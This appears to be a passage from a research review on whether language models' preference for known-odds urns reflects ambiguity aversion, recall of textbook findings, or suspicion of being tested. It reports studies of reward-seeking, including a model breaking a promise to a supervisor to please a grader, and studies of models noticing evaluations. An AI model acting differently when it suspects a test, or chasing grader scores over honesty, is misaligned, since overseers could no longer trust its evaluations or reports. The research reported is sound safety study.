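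Famous puzzles give similar results, even with more recent models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) rewrote 97 well-known logic puzzles so that each looked much the same but had an obvious answer. Every model did much better on the hard originals than on the trivial versions, and one kind of wrong answer reproduced the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same failure when it gave eleven models 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models answered real riddles more accurately than questions that only looked like riddles. The gap was significant for every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the most accurate overall at 91%.

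These experiments show that a familiar text can lead a model to give the familiar answer even when it no longer fits. But they can detect this only because the altered question has a correct answer. A preference between two urns can't be wrong in that way, so a model that chooses the known urn because it recalls the textbook answer gives the same reply as a model that prefers that urn.

### What a paraphrase leaves in place

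A study of exam questions suggests that rewording a problem only partly prevents a model from answering from memory. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) gave six models 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, each in three forms. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original wording, 56.4% on a paraphrase, and 54.5% on a version that described the key people or things instead of naming them.

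The same study tested for memorisation more directly by hiding one word of a question, or a wrong option, and asking the model to restore it. By this measure, the average model showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of 513 questions. That figure is probably too high, since a model can often guess a missing word from its context. The accuracy figures are also rough. Reddy M and Karmakar's breakdown by subject implies an accuracy of 66% on the original questions, not 61.5%, and GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, scored nine points higher on them than on the originals.

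Still, if even half of the questions were familiar, new wording reduced the models' accuracy surprisingly little. Their remaining accuracy presumably came partly from real knowledge of law or biology and partly from remembered answers that a model can reach from more than one wording. Accuracy alone can't separate the two. An urn problem in new words has the same weakness, because it rules out recall of the wording but not of the result.

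### Can a published result change a choice?

To repeat the textbook result, a model must know what other people choose and let that knowledge determine its own choice. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested the second step by putting reports of human behaviour in the prompts given to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The reports concerned loss aversion, not ambiguity.

In one experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models a report of an invented study in which people had accepted or refused bets on a coin toss. One version said the participants were loss averse, and the other said they were the opposite. The models then decided on the same bets themselves. Their loss aversion was measured by λ, the weight given to a loss relative to an equal gain, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after the first version and about 0.94 after the second. GPT-4o's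 moved less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The size of the invented study, either 43 or 10,583 participants, made almost no difference.

Real research had a similar effect. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract of a review that put human λ at 1.96, and 1.04 after it read a reanalysis that put the human figure at 1.07. The review described loss aversion as a bias, and GPT-4o adopted it anyway. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the supplied text, which is close to telling them to copy it, so the experiment with the invented study is better evidence.

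The control condition, which had no abstract in the prompt, matters more for textbook recall. In it, GPT-4o weighed losses barely more than gains (λ = 1.09), even though its training text must have contained many accounts of loss aversion, most of them reporting a strong effect. A result in the prompt changed its choices far more than what it had learned about the same result in training. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 never showed loss aversion in Bini and colleagues' test.

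Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested whether models would copy a human preference when doing so lowered their expected payoff. They told the models about two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and said that people preferred one of them. Each model then chose between a sure amount and a lottery that paid ten units of one currency or the other. When the sure amount was also ten units, the models followed the human preference in 37.5% of runs, taking the sure amount if it came in the favoured currency but not otherwise. When the sure amount was five units, so that following the human preference halved the expected payoff, they still did so in 17% of runs.

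This weakens a standard safeguard in urn experiments. A bonus of a few per cent on the unknown urn identifies a model that was only breaking a tie, but it may not change a copied answer, since some copied answers persisted even at a loss of 50%. The format also affects copying. When GPT-4o decided on all the coin-toss bets together instead of one after another, the report influenced it only where the gain and the loss were equal, so copying did not lower the expected payoff.

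### Naming the experiment

If knowledge from training needs a cue before it affects a choice, the experiment's name should be a strong cue. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) built PsyAgentBench around this idea, presenting each classic experiment in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and the content is either the textbook material or an invented equivalent with the same structure. If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, it is not a standing disposition of the model. An effect that disappears on invented content probably depends on memory of the original.

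The clearest example is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. A participant says which of several lines matches a reference line after other people, secretly working for the experimenter, have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of human answers go along with the group. In Bose's version, five scripted participants write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies. The invented version replaces the lines with strings of symbols. In the named condition, the prompt tells the model it is in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment.

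The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the human figures Bose compared them with. Framing is how much more often, in percentage points, the model takes a sure option when it is described as a gain than when it is described as a loss. Anchoring runs from 0, where an irrelevant number has no effect on the model's estimate, to 1, where the model gives that number as its estimate. Sunk cost is the extra share of answers, in percentage points, that continue a failing project because of money already spent.

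| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Invented, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Framing | 2.0 | 1.9 | 61.9 | 78.7 | about 50 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 |

gpt-oss-120B never followed the group without the name, but with it the model conformed in 83.3% of the trials that tested conformity, more than twice the human rate. In some answers, it stated the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway, so it had not misjudged the lines. Conformity fell to 39.2% on the invented symbols, so the textbook material contributed, but a large part of the effect carried over to content the model is unlikely to have seen.

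Llama 3.3 70B shows a pattern closer to plain memory. The name alone had almost no effect on it. Bose then added a sentence telling the model that it was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony. With both the name and this sentence, Llama conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook lines and only 3.8% on the invented symbols. Both prompts included the added sentence, so a general willingness to please the group can't explain the difference. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 96.7% and 85.8%.

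The textbook framing problem offers a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble in a disease outbreak, with the outcomes described either as lives saved or as lives lost. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the sure option under both descriptions. When the prompt named it, the model took the sure option 99.4% of the time for lives saved and 37.5% for lives lost, a framing effect of 0.619. The effect was larger, at 0.787, on the invented scenario, which was not medical.

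The framing effect was stronger on Bose's invented scenario (0.787) than on the textbook one (0.619). Memory of the published percentages would predict a stronger effect on the textbook problem, so Bose concludes that this narrow kind of recall can't explain the result. A learned script can explain it, because a model that has learned that framing experiments produce a gap between gains and losses can reproduce that gap on any content. A reaction to being tested would predict the same result. However, Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference could come from some peculiarity of the two stories.

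The name may also have acted as an instruction, because announcing a "conformity" experiment hints at what to do, even to a model that has never read about Asch. Bose accepts that this is possible but has not yet run the control of giving a task the wrong name. The sunk-cost results count somewhat against this possibility, because naming that effect made no difference. But the sunk-cost problems stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which may have outweighed any hint.

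PsyAgentBench did not include an ambiguity problem, and only its conformity experiment used more than one model, so most of the table describes gpt-oss-120B alone. The benchmark still shows that a model can produce a strong, human-looking effect on request without having any general tendency to show it. It also shows that one famous effect is a poor predictor of another, because the same model, under the same design, reproduced two textbook findings but not a third.

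### Models that know a study and still fail to reproduce it

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about memory. They rebuilt 12 classic studies, had ten models answer as participants, and ran the original statistical tests on the answers. Their main score estimates the probability that a model's data and the human data support the same conclusion. If the human data make an effect 99% likely and the model's data make it 20% likely, the two agree with probability 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80, or about 0.21.

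The models' average score was 0.397, but it should have been much higher if they could recite published findings. They scored lowest on the famous games of strategy, averaging 0.343, compared with 0.464 on the social psychology studies.

Liu and colleagues then tested for memory in two of the 12 studies. The first was the philosopher Joshua Knobe's work on side effects, in which a company chairman starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment. When the programme harms the environment, 82% of people say the chairman harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helps, only 23% say he helped intentionally. The second was the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much of $10 to send to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return.

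Four models answered each study in its original wording, in a paraphrase, and in a version that replaced the names of people, places and institutions with generic descriptions. On Knobe's study, the average score was 0.968 with the original text, 0.924 with the paraphrase and 0.916 without the names. On the Trust Game, the scores were 0.352, 0.321 and 0.345. The new wording made little difference to the scores, both on Knobe's study, where the models reproduced the human result well, and on the Trust Game, where they reproduced it badly.

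After the task, the researchers also asked two of the models whether they recognised the source and could name its authors or the type of experiment.

| Model | Knobe: recognised | Knobe: score | Trust Game: recognised | Trust Game: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

gpt-oss-120B could almost never name Knobe's study as the source, but it reproduced the result as well as DeepSeek, which named the study every time. Both models usually recognized the Trust Game, but neither reproduced its result. Recognizing a study was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for replicating it.

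This is good evidence against recall of the wording, at least for these two studies. It is much weaker evidence against the other two mechanisms, because the rewritten versions kept the structure, the quantities and the answer options. Ellsberg's problem, rewritten the same way, would still have two containers, 100 balls, two colours and one undisclosed mix, and anybody who had taken a course in decision theory would recognise it at once. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out every way earlier exposure could affect the answers.

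A model that can't name Knobe may still have learned that people call harmful side effects intentional, just as a student can remember a finding and forget who discovered it. A recognition rate of 5% therefore doesn't mean that the result was new to the model.

The 12 studies did not include Ellsberg's, and the failure on the Trust Game may not carry over to urns either. The published Trust Game result is a pattern across dozens of pairs of players who sent and returned different amounts, so no single reply can reproduce it. A model can reproduce the typical answer to Ellsberg's problem with one choice if it knows that "most people take the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls", so recognition could be enough for urns even though it was not enough for the Trust Game.

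### Knowing an answer and using it

Bose found that naming an experiment could produce an effect that was otherwise absent, while Liu and colleagues found that recognising one made no visible difference. Both can be right, even about gpt-oss-120B, which was tested in both studies, because the experiments measured different things. Bose changed the prompt before the model chose, whereas Liu and colleagues asked afterwards what the model could identify. A model may be able to name a study when asked, yet not use that knowledge when answering as a participant. GPT-4o's behaviour also supports this, since it was nearly indifferent to losses until it was shown an abstract that stated the finding.

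The mechanisms also differ. Rewriting the materials tests whether a model depends on particular words, and Bose's strongest effects depended little on them. A model that follows a script when a prompt contains the word "framing" would easily pass Liu and colleagues' rewriting test, because a paraphrase leaves the script intact. Liu and colleagues explain their models' failures similarly, suggesting that the models give the answers expected of a participant rather than the varied answers of a real population. A model that did this with Ellsberg's bets would choose the known urn every time.

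The urn results don't fit this pattern well, though. The urn experiments didn't tell the models whose problem they were facing, so they are comparable to Bose's textbook problems without a name. In that condition, gpt-oss-120B showed no conformity and almost no framing effect, whereas the models facing the urns showed ambiguity aversion close to 100%. If famous findings usually need a cue before they shape a model's choices, then either the preference for known odds is not recall, or the urns themselves are the cue.

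The second possibility is plausible, since the two urns rarely appear outside discussions of Ellsberg. But the disease problem is about as distinctive and famous, and gpt-oss-120B answered it like any other question until the prompt named it. Other models may be easier to trigger, since three of the four leading models in Bini and colleagues' study showed the human pattern on a related question about gains and losses that the prompt didn't name.

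Running the urn task in Bose's four versions would help to decide between these possibilities. The urn task also has an advantage over the conformity experiment, because the prompt could call it a replication of Ellsberg's 1961 experiment without mentioning ambiguity aversion. The name "Ellsberg" hints at which urn to choose only if the model learned the answer in training, whereas the word "conformity" itself describes the expected behavior.

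## The case that models suspect a test or a trap

A prompt that names Ellsberg's experiment points a model towards the published answer, but it also reveals that somebody is running an experiment. An urn problem without the name may reveal this too, because people rarely need a chatbot's help with a bet on coloured balls. A model could then choose the urn with known odds because of what it believes about the person asking, not because it dislikes unknown odds or remembers what people usually choose.

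### From a cue to a choice

Suspicion can explain a choice only if the prompt contains a cue, the model takes the cue as a sign of a test, it then guesses what the tester is looking for, and that guess changes its answer.

Urn experiments give models plenty of cues that they are being tested, such as reply formats that someone with a real decision to make would be unlikely to request. Bini and colleagues told their models to reply with a snippet of code containing four labelled fields and no other comment. Tak and colleagues asked for the text of one option and nothing else.

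A model may detect tests reliably without changing its answers. In people, awareness of an experiment has mixed effects. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) cites a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which the effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. But *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the results in a sample of more than 12,000. Models may be easier to influence than people, since the name of the conformity experiment had a large effect on gpt-oss-120B in Bose's study, though the name may have worked as an instruction.

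The near-unanimity of the urn results also counts against this explanation. Suppose a model takes each of the last three steps in 90% of runs. It then completes the chain in 73% of runs. If it chooses evenly between the urns in the rest, it picks the known urn 86% of the time overall. The urn experiments found figures close to 100%. But this argument is weaker when researchers repeat one prompt with little randomness, because a model that draws the inference once will probably draw it every time. Bini and colleagues used a moderate temperature, and Tak and colleagues removed all randomness from the models' output.

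What suspicion does to the choice depends on the guess about the tester's purpose.

| The model's guess | Choice at equal prizes | Choice with a small bonus on the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown urn is stacked against me | Known urn, though not always for both colours | Known urn, unless the suspicion is very slight |
| The grader wants a certain answer | Whichever answer the model thinks the grader wants | The same |
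| Nothing real is at stake | A tie, which some habit breaks | Unknown urn, if the model compares average payoffs |

### The unknown urn is stacked

Suppose a model thinks there is a chance *s* that somebody has stacked the unknown urn against it, and that it would win a bet on a stacked urn with chance *w*. If the urn is honest, the model considers both colours equally likely. Its overall chance of winning is then

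(1 − *s*)/2 + *s* × *w*

With *s* = 0.2 and *w* = 0, meaning a one-in-five suspicion that the unknown urn holds no winning balls, its chance of winning is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the known urn. The gap always equals *s* × (0.5 − *w*), so at equal prizes any suspicion of an unfavourable mix makes the known urn the better bet.

A small bonus doesn't identify this kind of chooser. If the known urn pays $100 and the unknown one $105, a model that values money in proportion to its amount takes the unknown urn only if it puts its chance of winning there at 47.6% or more. With *w* = 0, a suspicion of 5% lowers the chance below that. A model with *s* = 0.2 would keep choosing the known urn until the unknown urn's prize passed $125. A maxmin chooser who considers probabilities as low as 0.4 for each colour switches at the same point, so no series of bonuses could distinguish the two.

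Whether suspicion produces the full Ellsberg pattern depends on when the imagined trickster fills the urn. The table gives the model's chance of winning from the unknown urn, again with *s* = 0.2.

| What the model suspects | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| The trickster removes whichever colour wins | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The trickster removed the red balls before anyone chose a colour | 0.40 | 0.60 |
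| The trickster removed one colour beforehand, and the model can't guess which | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the unknown urn is stacked against whichever colour wins the bet, the known urn is better for both bets, and the Ellsberg pattern appears without any ambiguity aversion. If the contents were already fixed, only one colour can be underrepresented. A model that suspects that red is underrepresented should then choose the known urn when betting on red and the unknown urn when betting on black, while a model with no idea which colour it is should be indifferent between the urns.

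The choices in the published experiments could reflect either kind of suspicion. In Tak and colleagues' test, only red won, so suspecting a fixed shortage of red balls would be enough to explain the models' choices. That suspicion fits Bini and colleagues' two-colour question less well. But Bini and colleagues generally told the models to treat the parts of a question separately, and a model that did so could suspect a new trick in each part.

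The three-colour problem works in a similar way. *A Quantum Cognition Analysis of the Ellsberg Paradox* (2011) points out that Ellsberg never specified how the black and yellow balls get into the urn, so someone trying to trick the chooser could systematically put in fewer black balls than yellow. If the chooser thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the urn has no black balls, her chance of drawing black falls from 1/3 to about 0.27, and red becomes the better bet. But fewer black balls mean more yellow ones, so red-or-yellow has about a 0.73 chance of winning, against 2/3 for black-or-yellow. She therefore takes red-or-yellow, the opposite of the usual human answer. She shows the Ellsberg pattern only if she thinks the trickster changes the mix between the bets and removes the yellow balls for the second one. Red-or-yellow then has a 0.60 chance of winning, so black-or-yellow is better.

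Experimenters often let participants choose the winning colour themselves to reassure them. Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, explain why this may not be enough. If more people pick red than black, a participant may assume that the experimenter knows this and has put in fewer red balls to save money. With a language model the worry is, if anything, better founded, because an experimenter can ask it for a colour a hundred times beforehand and learn which one it picks. (Choosing the colour with a coin flip, as Raiffa suggested, would defeat even this trick.)

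Researchers have tried to remove the suspicion of rigging. One team had a four-year-old fill the urn, assuming that small children are less strategic than adults. To test whether such precautions matter, Li and colleagues divided 233 students into four groups. The experimenter set the mix for one group, another participant for the second, a lottery for the third, and random numbers from nature for the fourth. Aversion to ambiguity did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 58 students in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but its result agrees with Oechssler and Roomets's finding that a machine-filled urn was about as unpopular as one that a person could have rigged.

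Neither result carries over directly to a language model, because the model only reads a description of the urn, machine or child in the prompt. A model that distrusts the prompt has no reason to believe that description. Wording meant to remove the suspicion can also remove the ambiguity. If the prompt states that a fair lottery chose the number of red balls, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, the model can work out that the chance of red is one half.

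### The grader wants a certain answer

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model may learn to aim for the score itself. If such a model treats an urn question as graded, it will give whatever answer it predicts will score well.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether beliefs about a grader change what models do in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained the models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, written as though certain claims about graders were true. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test.

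The method compares two copies of the same model. For example, one copy learns that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while the company's leadership prefers double ones, and the other copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is favoring the grader's preference. The two preferences must conflict because, in early trials with only one stated preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whose preference a model was following.

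Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap in log odds grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

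These results are good evidence for the last step of the chain, that a belief about the tester can change a model's choice. The choice of quotation marks is also a fair parallel to the choice of urns, because neither option is correct and a model has little reason of its own to prefer one. But most of the tasks were short programming tasks, the evidence for growth comes from one training run, and none of the experiments involved ambiguity.

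With urns, a model would also have to guess what the grader wants. A grader might reward either of the literature's two answers, the usual human choice or the one from expected-utility theory. A grader who likes prudent advice would probably favour the known urn. Trying to please the grader therefore predicts the Ellsberg pattern only if models from different companies all make the same guess. The models in Bini and colleagues' experiment also date from before 2025, and if this tendency grows with reinforcement learning, it should have been weaker in them. But they had been trained on human ratings, which could produce a similar tendency.

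Suspicion can even lead a model to avoid the answer the grader seems to want. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model calls a stated grader preference a trap and follows the company's leadership instead. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and writes its code the way the user prefers. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how common such reasoning is. A model that reasoned this way about urns might suspect that the textbook answer is a trap and choose the unknown urn.

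Other models take the hint at face value. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, gives an example. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

### Nothing real is at stake

A model that thinks an urn question is a test may also conclude that nobody will draw a ball or be paid. It would then have no reason to prefer the known urn to the other, and would choose by some habit, such as picking the first option or the one described with more numbers.

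The most relevant discussion of missing stakes comes from research on risk rather than ambiguity. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) measured the risk preferences of 54 models and 547 people in several ways. The models and people answered survey questions, such as how likely they would be to take a skydiving class, and chose between a lottery with stated odds and a sure payment. The study also used dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. For the 29 models that passed checks of competence and consistency, survey scores predicted how risky a model's advice on the dilemmas was, but lottery scores did not.

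Fish and colleagues suggest that the lotteries failed partly because models often treated small-stakes lotteries as maths problems and gave the answer with the highest average payoff. With prizes of $10, 14 of the 29 models scored exactly as a pure expected-value maximiser would. Their differences emerged only when the prizes reached $1,000 or more. Given a choice between a 1% chance of $10 million and a sure $30,000, Grok 4.20 advised taking the gamble, which is worth $100,000 on average, while Claude Opus 5 advised taking the sure payment.

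The prizes in the published urn experiments were small, at $20 in Bini and colleagues' question and $30 in Tak and colleagues' sample prompt. A model that treats such a question as a maths problem, and has no reason to expect one colour more than the other, will calculate a 50% chance of winning with either urn. The lack of stakes could therefore contribute to the near-unanimous choice of the known urn, but only if models also tend to break ties in its favour. A small bonus for choosing the unknown urn should persuade a model that is only breaking a tie, whereas a model that suspects the urn is rigged would still refuse it.

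Fish and colleagues are unsure whether a question to a model resembles a human experiment with real money or one without. A model has no use for money, which suggests an experiment without it, but all its conversations may be "equally real" to it, which suggests an experiment with real money. Fish and colleagues add that evaluation awareness might make some conversations count for more than others, and that this awareness is hard to control for because the line between the laboratory and real life is less clear for models than for people.

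Their own lottery results count against the idea that models ignore stakes they can't collect. Models couldn't collect $10 or $10 million, yet their answers changed when the amounts were larger. But the lottery prompts asked for advice for a user who had been offered the money, so a model could have taken the stakes to be real for the user, whereas the urn prompts asked the model to choose for itself.

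### Do models voice suspicion?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, and some of these traces mention a test. Tak and colleagues reproduce several from small Qwen3 models. When Qwen3-8B was offered $20 or $30, its trace raised the possibility that the user was testing it and noted that the expected answer to such questions is sometimes the larger sum. When the choice was between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, the trace considered whether the question was testing a principle about getting money sooner, and the model answered that it was indifferent. When the researchers steered the model towards anger and repeated the $20 or $30 question, the trace raised the possibility that the $30 was a trap but dismissed it for lack of evidence, and the model chose the $30.

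In the $20 or $30 question, neither suspicion led to a worse choice, since the model took the larger sum both times. In a third run, where the prompt told it to act angry, it answered "Indifferent" but mentioned no test or trap. None of the traces concerns an urn, and all come from small models. Tak and colleagues picked them to show how steering changes the tone of the reasoning, not to measure how often suspicion occurs.

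Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 about suspicion directly. The model played a simulated slot machine without knowing the odds. In every round it chose whether to bet or stop, and labeled the machine as likely fair, likely biased or uncertain. A win paid twice the stake. On a machine where bets won only 35% of the time, the model answered "uncertain" in 93% of rounds and "likely biased" in 2%. On a fair machine, it answered "uncertain" in 72% of rounds and "likely fair" in 28%.

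This is some evidence against the idea that the model generally suspects gambles are rigged, because it rarely alleged bias, even when it was asked and the machine really was bad. However, the results gave it only weak evidence of bias. A 35% machine wins about 13 times in 37 rounds, and a fair one does that badly about one time in twenty. The model was also playing a rich, middle-income or poor gambler. Most of the data come from the poor gambler, who played 37 rounds on average, while the rich one usually stopped after the first. A real urn experiment would also be different, because the model would bet once and see no results.

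A limited search found no published trace in which a model expresses suspicion about an Ellsberg urn. Most urn experiments were not designed to produce one, since they ask only for a choice or a brief explanation. A model can also act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. Suspicion is therefore a plausible explanation for the urn choices, but nobody has tested it directly.

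### When suspicion is reasonable

A model that takes an urn problem for a test is usually right, so calling its suspicion an artifact does not mean the suspicion is mistaken. Human participants also have reason to be cautious when someone better informed offers them a bet. Li and colleagues note that people may dislike an uncertain bet more when somebody else, especially the experimenter, knows the contents of the urn.

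Human participants suspect the experimenter of stacking the urn to save money on prizes. A model that recognizes the prize is imaginary has less reason for this suspicion, because the experimenter saves nothing by removing red balls. A tester might still want to catch the model in an error, but the trap would then be in the reasoning the question invites, and the model couldn't avoid it by choosing the urn with 50 red balls.

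Even when a model's suspicion is reasonable, it is still a rival explanation to ambiguity aversion, because it explains the choice with ordinary probabilities. If a model thinks it has a 0.40 chance of winning each of two separate bets on the ambiguous urn, it maximises expected utility by choosing the urn that offers 0.50.

The two explanations also predict different advice. A supplier who won't disclose a failure rate may be hiding a bad one, and both a suspicious model and an ambiguity-averse one would rate the offer lower. But when a farmer asks about a new crop whose yield nobody has measured, no one is hiding anything. The suspicious model would have no reason to rate the crop lower for the missing figure, while the ambiguity-averse model would still prefer a familiar crop.

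## How well models notice tests, and whether noticing changes what they do

Researchers can now measure fairly well whether models notice tests. They know much less about how noticing affects behaviour, and most of the evidence comes from coding tasks and safety tests rather than bets.

### Asking a model to spot a test

The most direct way to measure whether a model notices tests is to show it the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Joe Needham and colleagues with the first systematic measurement of this kind, in 2025. They tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model completes a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor.

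AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model scores three tests at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations at 0.6 and 0.2. The test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a test and a real conversation, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

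EvalDetectBench updates Needham's method and works in four steps.

1. The researchers collected 746 transcripts. Of these, 413 came from tests, including exam questions, coding problems and attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. The other 333 came from real use, such as public chats and coding sessions.
2. Twelve models acted as judges. Each read a transcript followed by a question with two possible answers, for example whether the exchange was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. An answer of "test" counted as 1 and "real use" as 0.
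3. For each judge, the researchers took a fifth of the transcripts and tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20, which makes 21,699 combinations. They kept the one that best separated tests from real use.
4. A transcript's score was the share of the chosen questions to which the judge answered "test". The AUROC came from these scores.

Needham and colleagues picked five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same five. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that a fixed set underestimates some models by up to 0.08, because a question that works well for one model can be nearly useless for another. Some of the thousands of combinations of questions will look good by luck, so they also checked the chosen questions on transcripts they hadn't used to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still reached 0.91 and GPT-5.1 reached 0.82.

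On the full collection, AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. All twelve judges were released between April 2025 and March 2026, so today's models are probably better. Even an AUROC of 0.89 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the real conversation as more likely to be a test about one time in nine.

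A judge's answer also depends on how the question is asked. For one set of business tasks and one set of coding tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered that the transcript came from a benchmark. When asked about the motive behind the same transcripts, it nearly always answered that somebody wanted a practical task done. Another task was to produce a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, with a note that the final message would be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real workplaces review work too.

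### The writer of the transcript affects the score

Part of what these scores measure has nothing to do with tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues took real coding sessions in which six different models had written the replies, and had the same six models judge all of them. Every session was real, so the identity of the model that wrote the replies should have made no difference. In fact it accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, meaning the total spread around their average. Differences between judges accounted for 27%, and most of the rest came from differences between individual conversations. (The figure does not mean that 11.25% of the verdicts were wrong.)

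All the judges rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. To find out why, the researchers cut each conversation down to the user's first message and one reply, either the original model's or the judge's own. Opus 4.5's conversations looked the least like tests with the original replies, but the most like tests with the judges' replies. The style of Opus 4.5's replies had therefore hidden that the requests sent to it looked more like tests than those sent to the other models.

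Any comparison between models depends partly on which model wrote the replies being judged. Judges will separate real conversations from tests more easily if the real ones consist mainly of Claude's replies than if they consist mainly of GPT's, and will seem better at noticing tests than they are. Replacing up to nine of the last messages in a conversation did not remove the effect. A statistical correction brought the results closer to those from real conversations by the judge's own family of models. An urn experiment largely avoids the problem if the judge sees only the prompt and no replies.

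### Noticing without a prompt

EvalDetectBench measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. In an urn experiment nobody asks, so a model that can recognise tests may still not consider whether it is in one.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. The question may also suggest to the model that it is being tested. AUROC partly protects against this because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if the hint raises every score by the same amount. It doesn't protect against a hint that affects scores for ambiguous conversations more than scores for obvious tests.

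Most evidence that models notice tests without being prompted comes from what they write in their answers or in the reasoning before them. In an early case from 2024, Claude 3 Opus was being tested on whether it could find one sentence in a long text, and it speculated that someone had inserted the sentence as a joke or to check that it was paying attention. Claude 3 Opus was also one of Bini and colleagues' four leading models, so at least one of the four could suspect a test without a hint.

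Such remarks were common by the following year. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to safety researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. According to the model's system card (the technical report a developer publishes with a new model), the rate of stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Training seems to produce test awareness even when developers try to keep it out. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described an experiment in which his team removed every example showing awareness from an early stage of training. The rate of awareness still rose later in the same short run. Hobbhahn expects the same at any company that trains models by reinforcement learning.

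*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's most recent figures from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews transcripts of simulated conversations, and another model scores each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice, so the figures are not rates of stated awareness. For the earlier Mythos Preview, *Overview*, a summary of that model's card, gives the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered whether it was being tested. The table lists these figures with the older ones, but they count different things, so only the last four rows are comparable.

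| Model | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | up to 1 in 3 | Apollo's scheming tests in which the reasoning mentioned an evaluation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% rising to 80% | stated awareness, over the course of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 29% | audit transcripts in which the model privately considered a test |
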